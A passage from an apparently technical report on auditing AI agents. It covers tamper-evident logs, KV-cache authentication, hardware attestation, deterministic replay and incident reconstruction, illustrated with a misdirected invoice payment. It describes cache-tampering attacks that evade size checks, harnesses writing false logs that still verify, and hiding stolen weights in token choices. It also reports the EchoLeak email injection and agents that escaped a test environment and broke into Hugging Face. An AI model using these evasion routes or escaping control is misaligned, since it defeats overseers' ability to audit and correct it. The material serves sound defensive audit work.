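where H is the hash function, Lᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and ‖ means joining the two together. Suppose entry 40 contains the rejected draft. Changing 9023 to 4471 in that entry changes L₄₀, which changes L₄₁ and every later hash. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers the entries, so that its checking tool can tell a missing entry from an edited one.

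Someone who controls the whole log can still edit entry 40 and recompute everything after it. As *AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out, they could also delete the log or substitute a new chain. The defence, called anchoring, is to regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the firm. A rewritten chain won't contain the hash the outsider holds. Entries made since the last anchor remain exposed, so *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems anchor after every privileged action. For the invoice agent, that would mean sending out 960 hashes a day (about 31 KB), which wouldn't reveal any invoices.

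*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes two established models for protecting records against alteration. A timestamping service can sign a hash of the data together with the time, which proves that the data existed by then. Certificate Transparency, which tracks website certificates, uses a public log that anyone can check for deletions. An append-only log inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

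A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation. It protects against alteration by anyone without the key, such as an intruder who changes data on its way between two servers. It can't settle a dispute between two parties who share the key, because either could have produced the hash.

Digital signatures avoid that problem by using two keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, so anyone can check a signature but only someone with the private key can make one. A signature protects the log from undetected alteration by everyone except the signer and anyone who steals the private key. If the firm signs its own log, an outsider can tell that the firm vouched for it, but the firm could have signed a false log.

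### What the hash has to cover

A hash can't reveal differences in data left out of its calculation. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found this problem in stores that let several model servers share KV caches. Three connectors for vLLM looked up caches by a hash that covered the tokens and a few details such as the model's name, but not the adapter or the version of the weights. Two servers with different adapters would compute different keys and values for the same prompt but use the same hash, so one could receive the other's cache. In the tests, this lowered accuracy from 94% to 64% without producing an error message.

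An auditor who finds such a hash in a log therefore knows the tokens but not which cache the model used. Song and colleagues add the adapter, the precision and version of the weights, and the number format of the cache. These need identifiers that mean the same thing on every server. One server may call an adapter number 3 while another calls it number 5, so a hash of the adapter file is safer.

A server can also hash the cache itself. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block after the server computes it and checking the hash before every reuse. If the hash no longer matches, the server discards the block and recomputes it. This check catches blocks that changed in memory, but not blocks that were already wrong when the server first hashed them.

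### Authenticating caches between agents

When one agent passes its KV cache to another, altering the numbers in the cache can change the answer without changing any text. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested this with several specialist agents, each holding part of the evidence needed to answer a question. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short visible statement and its full KV cache. All the agents in the main experiment ran on Qwen3-4B, and the caches totaled about 279 MB per question.

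The caches helped when nobody interfered. On 65 questions from the HiddenBench benchmark, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with text alone. Word overlap with the right answer (F1) was 48.6% with caches and 36.9% without. With so few questions, the difference in exact answers could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +23.1 percentage points). The benefit is clearer in a much larger test of 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, where the same model scored 45.0% with caches and 24.4% with text.

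Brito and Baquero then altered the cache of one specialist per question, changing only the entries for its unwritten reasoning, not those for its prompt. In these runs, the coordinator scored 32.3% with unaltered caches. They tried two checks. In the first, a verifier read the visible statements. The second rejected a cache if its numbers were unusually large compared with those of the other specialists.

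| Change to one specialist's cache | No check | Reading the statements | Checking the size of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with random numbers | 0% | 15.4% | 33.8% |
| Multiplied by eight | 0% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Optimised to do damage while keeping a normal size | 7.7% | Not reported | 7.7% |

Reading the statements recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, because a specialist's statement could look plausible even when its cache was corrupted. The size check caught every crude alteration but none of the 65 optimised ones. The optimised attack required access to the coordinator's weights, which an intruder on a self-run server might well have.

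A more reliable defence checks whether the numbers have changed, rather than what they look like. Each specialist attaches a manifest listing its own identity, the session, the model, a hash of its visible statement, the cache's shape and type, and a hash of the cache's contents. The specialist authenticates the manifest with a keyed hash, though a firm that wanted outsiders to check it could use a digital signature instead. The coordinator accepted all 774 unaltered payloads and rejected all 295 altered ones.

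Those perfect scores mostly confirm that the code works, since a keyed hash should reject any change. The earlier runs had saved descriptions of the caches but not their full contents, so the replayed test checked only those descriptions. In separate small tests on real tensors, the hash check rejected a single changed value, a wrong session and a wrong key. For the invoice agent, checking the session would stop a cache from one invoice being used for another.

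When a specialist's manifest fails, the coordinator can discard that specialist's cache and use the rest. On HiddenBench, discarding the cache gave 33.8% exact answers, while replacing it with the specialist's text gave only 18.5%. On 100 HotPotQA questions, replacing it with text did slightly better, 46% to 45%.

The manifest protects a cache only after the specialist has authenticated it. A compromised specialist can compute a harmful cache, attach a valid keyed hash and pass the check.

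### A watermark inside the cache

*KVMARK* tries to close that gap by adding a pattern to the cache. In each attention head, it adds a small positive or negative amount to 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value vector. A secret key determines which numbers change and in which direction, and a checker with the same key scores how well the cache fits the pattern. The checker accepts any score above 0.01. Across 1,500 honest handoffs between four agents, the score averaged 0.307 and never fell below 0.291, while checks with wrong keys scored at most 0.007.

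This check works well against a cache copied from elsewhere. When the secret key also depended on the question, the checker rejected 499 of 500 caches copied from an earlier question. The check can also reveal an agent that ignored its input. Each agent adds to the cache it receives, so the first agent's pattern should still be in the final cache. When a later agent discarded its input, the first agent's pattern passed the check in at most 5 of 500 cases.

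The evidence on altered caches is much weaker than the paper's claim of 100% detection. The checker flags a cache when its score falls below 0.01, but all the altered caches counted as "detected" scored above that. The checker had found the watermark, so it would have accepted them:

| Alteration | Answers correct | Average score | Result at the 0.01 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 0.307 | Accepted |
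| Moderate noise in the values | 0% | 0.291 | Accepted |
| Strong noise in the keys and values | 1.0% | 0.036 | Accepted |
| Targeted change to the keys and values | 1.4% | 0.302 | Accepted |

Raising the threshold would catch the strong noise but not the targeted change, whose average score is well within the honest range. *KVMARK* also compares scores layer by layer and correctly identified all 17 layers altered in one test. However, the test compared each altered cache with its original, which a real checker wouldn't have.

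A manifest would catch all three alterations if they happened in transit. Neither a manifest nor a watermark catches a compromised agent that reads its input, adds harmful content and then marks or authenticates the result with its own key. Watermarking is also slow with the current code. Embedding the watermark took 224 milliseconds for 14 tokens, and the time scales with length, so a 10,000-token invoice would take roughly 160 seconds. The manifest is the better choice for the firm.

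### What the provenance standards can express

A manifest describes one handoff, while a provenance record shows where a piece of data came from, what changed it and who vouches for it. Several standards exist for such records, but none appears to have a dedicated field for soft inputs or KV caches.

The most general option is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or software responsible. The firm could use it to state that a training job used a set of invoices and produced a soft prompt. PROV allows extra fields but doesn't itself make a record tamper-evident, so the firm would have to sign the record separately.

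The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its content credentials for media files. They are signed records that travel with an image, a video or a document. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4, shows how to list a generative model's inputs. The guide includes labels for text prompts and for settings such as random seeds, but none for a soft input or a cache. A firm could attach either as generic data, though other software probably couldn't interpret it. Content credentials would be more useful for the scanned invoice, because the paper merchant could sign the scan and the firm could check that nobody had altered it on the way.

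In-toto and SLSA come from software security. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches claims about it in a format that anyone can define, so it could describe a soft prompt or even a saved cache. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, recommends a format of this kind for recording how software was built, including the build system, its settings and its inputs. Training a soft prompt is similar enough to building software that this format fits. SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November 2025.

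Model signing applies the same idea to a model's files. Under the Open Source Security Foundation's 2025 specification, the publisher signs a list of the files' hashes. If the list covers the tokenizer file, a firm that checks the signature would notice an edit like the one in Divyanshu's attack. The publisher's signature can't cover a soft prompt that the firm trains later, but the firm can sign the soft prompt's file itself.

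These methods all work best with files. A soft prompt is a file, but a KV cache may exist for only a few seconds and change with every token. The firm would do better to record a cache's inputs, and to add a manifest if the cache moves between agents.

### A record for one soft prompt

Suppose the firm replaces 900 words of payment rules with a soft prompt. Its provenance record could look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

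| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | payment-rules-v3: 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers, 160 KB |
| SHA-256 hash | 5c1e…a907 |
| Trained by | Finance systems team, job 2217 |
| Trained on | 6,200 approved payments from 2025, hash 81d0…3f6b |
| Model it fits | Llama-3.1-8B, weights hash e47a…12cc, no adapter |
| Position in the prompt | After the system prompt, before the invoice |
| Approved by | Head of accounts payable, 14 October 2026 |
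| Signed by | Training server |
| Runs that loaded it | 30411, 30412, 30415 |

The training server can't sign the last row because those runs haven't happened yet. Instead, the model server should sign a short statement containing the soft prompt's hash for each run, and the auditor can collect these statements. Someone investigating run 30412 could then retrieve the exact vectors, and someone who found a fault in the soft prompt could list every payment it might have affected.

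The server's exact check would reject these vectors, so the firm would need a narrow exception that accepts a sequence of vectors only if its hash appears in a signed and approved record. The log then needs only a 32-byte hash per run to identify the soft prompt, as long as the firm keeps one copy of the file.

An engineer who fills in the record by hand could train on extra examples that favour 9023 and list only the approved payments. SLSA's higher build levels address this by having the build platform generate and sign the record. The firm's training server should likewise fetch and hash the data itself rather than rely on what the engineer reports. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the soft prompt is safe, since the 6,200 approved payments could include fraudulent ones.

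### When the operator is not trusted

Under the measures described so far, whoever runs the server could replace the logging code and sign whatever it produced. Hardware attestation makes this harder by having the processor report which software it is running. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a virtual machine whose memory the operator's other software cannot read. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it. An outside auditor sends a random number, and the processor returns a report containing that number and the hash, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number shows that the report is new. The auditor then compares the hash with the hash of a version that somebody has reviewed.

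The key that signs the log can be tied to this report, so that only the reviewed software receives the key. If the operator changes the software to omit rejected drafts, the hash changes and the new version can't get the key. The software can also hash the weights, adapters and soft prompts as it loads them and include those hashes in the log. The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the reviewed code, but not the operator's account of what the server loaded.

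Attestation wouldn't have prevented the SGLang cache bug, because a processor can attest faulty software too. It also doesn't show that a payment came from the attested server, since the operator could run an unattested copy next to it and send some payments from there. To prevent that, the payment tool should refuse any call that lacks a signature from the attested server, and someone other than the operator should control the tool.

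Physical access is a more serious weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap a server's memory and extract Intel attestation keys, which let an attacker forge reports. An operator that houses its own server could do this, but a remote intruder couldn't. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when an independent data centre houses the hardware.

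### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature or a hash chain shows that data hasn't changed since someone signed or hashed it, but the data could have been false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to aider's log and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

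Omissions can also be unintentional. Another agent, SWE-agent, rejects some replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Signing those logs would have preserved them accurately, including the gaps.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signing a log can't show that nothing was left out of it. Suppose a firm claims that a clerk approved every payment its agent made in March, and offers a signed log of ten approved payments. In one history, those were the only payments. In another, the agent made an eleventh without approval and the harness left it out of the log. The signed log is the same in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same result in both. If the rule confirms the claim, it will be wrong in the second history. A bank statement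 would distinguish the two histories, because the bank writes it and the firm can't alter it.

Disproving the claim is easier, because it takes only one payment on the bank statement that is missing from a complete, independent list of approvals.

The same argument applies to hidden inputs, but a bank statement can't show those, so the second record has to be made where the input is visible. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing it with the agents' own logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading was much less reliable in a different set of 115 altered logs, where one AI model detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals.

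A ledger between the harness and the model could also record any vectors in a request. It would not capture an adapter that the server loaded or a cache left over from an earlier turn, because neither passes through that point. To check for those, an outsider needs either an attested server that records them or enough saved inputs to rerun the model and compare the results.

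## Replaying a run to check the record

Replay tests whether the saved inputs are enough to explain what the model did. An auditor loads the recorded weights, adapters, tokenizer and settings on a separate machine, feeds in the recorded tokens and compares the results with the recorded output. If they don't match, the record is incomplete or wrong, or the replay differs from the original run in some other way. Unlike the paired cache test, replay doesn't require the auditor to guess the hidden input.

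Using a separate machine matters because the server that paid 9023 might still have an unrecorded adapter loaded. Rerunning the invoice there would then pay 9023 again, and the record would look complete.

A successful replay shows only that the recorded inputs can produce the recorded output. An employee who edited the logged invoice to show the account ending in 9023 could create a record that still replays perfectly, so the auditor first needs reason to trust that nobody has altered the record.

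### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, can't represent any number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Servers usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

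A server adds numbers in whichever order is fastest at the time. It processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects which GPU programs (kernels) it runs and how they divide up the sums, as Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent*. A server also groups its additions differently when it processes a 100-token prompt and then generates 50 tokens than when it processes all 150 tokens at once. Auditors usually process all the tokens at once because the output already exists, so a replay can differ from the original run even on an idle machine.

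Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K under three different loads. They always took the model's most likely token, so random sampling could not cause differences between runs. In SGLang's standard mode, the text still changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33.

Individual tokens change much less often. *MarginGate* (2026) varied the batch size for five models on three benchmarks, which changed between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens, counting only those before the two texts diverged. But if each token independently has a 0.5% chance of changing, a 300-token answer has only a 22% chance of coming out the same.

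Hardware also affects a model's logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. *EigenAI* (2026) found that logits differed by about one part in ten million between two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H100.

Sampling is deliberately random, but software generates the random numbers from a seed, so recording the seed makes them repeatable. The same random numbers can still lead to different tokens if the logits have shifted slightly. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used the same seed to request 1,000 responses to one prompt from OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini. They merged the responses into a tree, and about 5% of its points had more than one continuation. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, only 0.2% did.

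### Deterministic serving and its cost

Some servers avoid these differences by fixing the order of the arithmetic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a deterministic server as one that gives bit-for-bit identical logits whenever the model, setup, prompt and random number generator state are the same. Both vLLM and SGLang have modes designed to do this, and Qin and colleagues tested each with two ways of computing attention.

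On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. The fourth, in SGLang, matched on only 3 of 384 pairs when the test compared logits from generating a text with logits from processing the same text as a prompt. An auditor makes this comparison when replaying a run in one pass. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every kind of test. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a mode labelled "deterministic" gives exact replay for a particular model.

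Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, that matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that it is deterministic, assuming the compiler and GPU work as expected. Part of the proof addresses stale caches by showing that every entry the server keeps for reuse equals what it would compute afresh from the tokens before it. Vosti runs on a single GPU so far, and it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

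Determinism is different from correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

Making runs exactly repeatable used to slow servers down considerably. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones cut a server's total throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower kernels. It proposes generating tokens with the faster kernels, checking them with a fixed order of arithmetic, and regenerating any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than servers that use only kernels whose results don't depend on the batch.

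Detent (November 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Its latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of a standard server, and even a 17% slowdown wouldn't matter for the invoice agent. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang had 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard latency, though the largest gaps came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. In two cases where Xin and colleagues kept each server within its capacity, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

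With a deterministic server, the firm could use a much stricter test. *EigenAI* computed one hash over the prompt, logits and tokens of each run, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines. If the firm stored such a hash with each payment, a replay could expose an unlogged input that changed even one logit, even if the output text stayed the same. But Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, so the firm would have to record the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the server version and the kernel settings, and still have access to that hardware when a complaint arrived.

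### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Most runs that auditors investigate will come from ordinary servers, where a few mismatches are normal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ways to tell normal mismatches from real faults, designed to check whether a company is serving a model as advertised.

The simpler method, Token-DiFR, needs only the prompt, the output, the weights and the sampling seed. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the highest total. For token i, the total is

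zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number. Anyone with the seed can recreate every gᵢ. The auditor feeds the prompt and recorded output through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at each position. At every step, the model sees the recorded earlier tokens, so one mismatch doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. If t is the recorded token and t̂ is the one the replay would have chosen, the score is

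δ = z(t̂) − z(t)

The score is zero if the tokens match, small if they were nearly tied, and large if another token was far ahead in the replay. Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme scores, average the rest over many tokens, and compare the result with averages from runs known to be sound.

The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal vectors. The server has to save a short fingerprint of them while it generates the text, so an auditor can't use this method on a run that was logged without fingerprints. The method doesn't need the seed, but it doesn't check the sampling, so someone could write any text, run the model over it and save fingerprints that match.

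One fault that Karvonen and colleagues tested was quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Fault | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC with false alarms under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
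| Weights cut to 4 bits | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| KV cache cut to 8 bits | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| KV cache cut to 8 bits | Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

Both methods detect 4-bit weights quickly. The last column matters more for an auditor who might accuse someone, and the smaller faults are much harder to detect in that column. Token-DiFR did better when the auditor's hardware and software matched the server's.

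No published study appears to have tested whether either method can detect hidden prompts or soft inputs. A hidden input changes the logits, as quantisation does, so it should presumably raise the scores if it affects enough tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence for this by accident when they checked five companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B. Two with high scores were using an older system prompt and message format. The researchers think this explains much of the difference, but they didn't separate it from other possible causes.

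*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) looks for hidden prompts directly. It takes two guesses about a hidden system prompt and calculates which one makes the model's responses more likely. In one example, the hidden prompt made a model love either owls or trains, and the model then wrote sequences of numbers. Adding up the evidence from 30 sequences distinguished the two prompts with an AUC of 0.96. This method needs no seed or replay, but the investigator has to guess what the hidden prompt might be.

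### How many tokens an auditor needs

Suppose a sound replay of the invoice agent matches 98% of tokens, and a replay missing one of the original inputs matches 90%. These rates are invented but plausible. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, sound runs matched between 95% and nearly 100% of tokens, those with 4-bit weights 92% to 93%, and those with the wrong seed 76% to 85%.

Each token changes the odds that an input is missing. A mismatch is five times as likely if one is (10% against 2%), so it multiplies the odds by 5. A match is slightly less likely (90% against 98%), so it multiplies them by about 0.918. If an input really is missing, the average change per token, in natural logarithms, is

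0.9 × ln(0.90/0.98) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.02) = −0.0766 + 0.1609 = 0.0843

An auditor needs about 82 tokens on average, only a few sentences, to reach evidence of 1,000 to 1. This is ln 1,000, or 6.91, divided by 0.0843 per token.

Results vary widely between runs. If an input is missing, the auditor should expect about eight mismatches in 82 tokens, but five or eleven would not be unusual. Five mismatches give odds of only about 4 to 1 that an input is missing, while eleven give more than 100,000 to 1. Clearing a sound run takes more tokens, about 135 for odds of 1,000 to 1 that nothing is missing, because each match is weak evidence.

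These figures also depend on the two possibilities being equally likely to begin with. If only one run in 1,000 has a missing input, evidence that favors a missing input by 1,000 to 1 raises the odds to about even.

**The calculation treats tokens as independent, but they aren't.** Giving the model the recorded text at every step removes the largest source of dependence, but mismatches can still cluster where several tokens have similar probabilities or where rounding has altered the cache. If mismatches always came in pairs, 82 tokens would provide as much evidence as 41 independent ones, and the odds would fall from 1,000:1 to about 32:1.

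The assumed match rates matter just as much. If a sound replay really matched 95% of tokens instead of 98%, the formula would give almost no evidence either way, however long the run was. Karvonen and colleagues measured 95% for a sound run of Qwen3-30B-A3B on different serving software, slightly below the 96% they measured with the KV cache cut to 8 bits. The auditor should therefore measure the normal rate by replaying other invoices on the same setup. This needn't cost much. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured replay noise on standard vLLM for less than $10 of rented GPU time.

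### How much can hide in the noise

An unlogged input could still influence a run that passes replay, as long as it changed only tokens that were nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues worked out a limit on this influence while studying a different threat, in which an attacker who controls a model server smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. The attacker can encode data by choosing one acceptable word over another, so a stricter check on word choice leaves less room for data.

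One defence logs every input, output and seed, then reruns a random sample on a separate, trusted server. For each position, the checker works out the set A of tokens that rounding differences could plausibly have produced. An attacker can send at most log₂|A| bits at that position without failing the check. In experiments, more than one token was acceptable at about 2% of positions.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the introduction gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. For a 1,000-token output, the first rate would mean up to ten false alarms per run, and the second about one every ten runs.

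The same reasoning limits what a hidden input could have done to the invoice agent. If 2% of tokens have two acceptable options and the rest have one, a 1,000-token output that passes can reflect at most about 20 bits of hidden influence. A ten-digit account number takes about four tokens. Even if all four were branching points, a hidden input could have chosen among only 16 numbers, each made up of tokens that were almost equally likely in the replay. It could have decided a close choice between two accounts, but it couldn't have supplied an arbitrary number. The 2% is a rough average, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more branching points.

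The limit also fails if someone can choose the seed. Suppose the agent would pay 9023 once in a thousand tries. A dishonest operator could keep rerunning the invoice with new seeds until the agent made that payment, then save only that run. The record would replay perfectly because it omits only the discarded attempts. The firm should have a trusted component generate the seed before each run and log every retry.

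Checking a run takes less time than generating it, because the checker only has to process existing text. A model can do this about three to five times as fast as it can write new text, according to Rinberg and colleagues. The time saving is smaller for the invoice agent, because most of its 10,000 tokens per invoice are in the prompt, which the original run also processed quickly.

If 1% of messages are suspect, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The agent makes roughly that many payments in half a day. To check a single disputed payment, the firm has to replay only one run, at negligible cost.

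### When replay doesn't work

Replay requires the original model. A firm that runs an open-weight model can archive the weights, but once a provider retires a hosted model, its customers can no longer rerun it. The provider still could if it kept the weights and a working copy of the old serving software. A newer model with a similar name can't replace it, because any difference in output could come from the change of model.

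Even while a hosted model is available, customers usually can't use DiFR on it, because both methods need the weights. The provider can run the check, but customers then have to trust the result. When the auditor has the weights but the server didn't record its seed, the auditor can instead measure how probable the recorded tokens are in the replay. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect faults such as quantisation. It is also easier to fool. When they cut the weights to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature to hide the change, detection was little better than chance.

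An auditor can check a temperature-zero run without the seed, because the replay only has to confirm that each recorded token had the highest logit. But this doesn't help with Anthropic's newer models, which reject non-default temperatures. Auditors' needs also conflict with security advice from Rinberg and colleagues, who recommend that providers protect model weights by keeping log probabilities private and stopping users from setting seeds.

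The most serious problem for the invoice agent is an input that changes only the decisive tokens. In a 1,000-token output, a sound replay would have about 20 mismatches, and four wrong tokens in the account number would raise that to 24. Chance often causes a difference of that size, so the overall match rate would look normal. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated fault that affected 1% of sampling steps. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they missed the fault when they averaged the scores, but detected it with 10,000 tokens when they used only the most extreme scores.

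An auditor investigating a known bad payment can look directly at the account number. If the replay gives its first token a probability of 0.0001, that token is much stronger evidence than an ordinary mismatch. It could still be bad luck, because an agent that makes 960 payments a day would draw a 1-in-10,000 token at that step about once every ten days. To check, the auditor can use the seed to replay the step with the same random numbers. If 4471 still comes out far ahead, sampling didn't produce the wrong number, and the auditor should look for a missing input or a server fault.

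The auditor can also feed in the first three digits of the wrong account number and check whether the replay confidently predicts the other seven. If it does, the number is probably stored somewhere the replay can reach, such as the weights, a recorded adapter or an overlooked part of the prompt. If it doesn't, the original run probably got the number from something the record doesn't contain.

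## Reconstructing an incident from an incomplete record

Suppose the paper merchant complains nineteen days after the payment. The session in which the agent paid the invoice has ended, the firm has restarted its server twice, and somebody has emptied the account ending in 9023. Many investigations start this late, with some evidence gone and more disappearing every day. The investigator should first save the evidence that will disappear soonest, then work out the order of events, list the possible causes, test them, and report how much confidence the tests justify.

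### Saving what disappears first

For an agent on the firm's own server, the order is roughly this:

| Evidence | When it usually disappears | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| The session's KV cache | When the session ends or the server needs the memory | A copy of the cache, with its session ID |
| Loaded weights, adapters and steering vectors | At the next restart or reload | Hashes of what is in memory as well as the files on disk |
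| Start-up command and settings | At the next restart | The command that the running server actually used |
| Requests held by a proxy or gateway | Within hours or days | Whole requests, including any vectors |
| Transcripts, emails, approvals and bank records | After months or years | Copies, with their hashes |

The investigator should copy memory before disk because someone could load a harmful adapter and later put the original file back. The investigator should also copy the cache before asking the agent why it paid 9023, because typing a question into the live session adds entries to the cache and could trigger compaction.

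After nineteen days, the first three rows are gone. They would have survived only if an alarm had saved them on the day of the payment.

For high-risk AI systems, preservation is partly a legal matter. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating a serious incident in any way that alters the system and could affect a later assessment of the causes. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 if the incident may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

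A KV cache won't last until a 15-day deadline, or even a two-day one, so a provider has to save it long before then. Restarting the server to try out a fix could arguably breach Article 73, because a restart erases evidence. Article 73, like the Act's logging duties, probably doesn't bind the firm, but preserving the evidence still makes sense.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines they knew of and began rebuilding the cluster. They also preserved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Those files contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in,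 which helped establish that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI also restricted access to the weights of the main model involved. The outside investigators therefore could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The restriction was reasonable because the model had just attacked another company, but it ruled out replay during the investigation. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could presumably still allow a controlled rerun.

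### Putting events in order

The timeline can rule out a cause or make it plausible again. Suppose the harness logged the payment to 9023 at 10:42, and the approval system logged the rejected draft at 10:44. The draft then seems to have come too late to have affected the payment. But the bank, which processes these transfers instantly, recorded the payment at 10:46. If the bank's times for other payments that day are also four minutes later than the harness's, the harness's clock was slow and the draft came first.

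METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, received roughly 1,300 transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

The investigators also estimated how much of the record was missing. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board, which survived separately from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The firm could do the same by picking payments from its bank statement and looking for each one in the harness log.

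Some of the gaps came from resets of the agents' containers. A reset deleted recent activity from the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the message board. An agent could therefore have read its own message with no record, in its memory or transcript, of having written it. This resembles an incomplete rollback, except that the leftover text was on the board instead of in a KV cache.

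An investigator tracing a number through a log also has to beware of false source labels. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line defeated a simple check of where content came from in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. An invoice could contain the words "source: supplier register". The investigator can guard against this by matching each tool result to the call that produced it and ignoring any statement of origin within the result.

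### Listing possible causes

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups, which form a chain. System factors are choices made in building the agent, such as its training and the code around the model (the harness). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. If a stale cache misdirected the payment, the system factor would be a harness that deleted rejected drafts from the transcript but not from the cache. The contextual factor would be a draft naming 9023, and the cognitive error would be using that number instead of the one in the register.

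Each group requires different evidence. Ezell and colleagues want inputs and outputs logged separately for every component, because a filter or a piece of parsing code can cause an incident too. They also ask for:

- the exact model version, random seed and temperature
- a log of changes to the training and the surrounding code
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it
- for serious incidents, access to the model itself in the same runtime environment

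They recommend a standard retention period that can be extended when an investigation begins, and longer retention for agents that make purchases or financial decisions. Some providers offer zero-retention agreements, which may make a full investigation impossible.

Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data, as a case study. Microsoft's public notices describe what happened, but the researchers could not tell from these whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would need the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to find out.

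They state that reconstruction needs the complete inputs to the model, but their table of useful information omits KV caches, adapters and supplied vectors. An investigator who used the table as a checklist could collect everything on it and still miss the cause of the payment.

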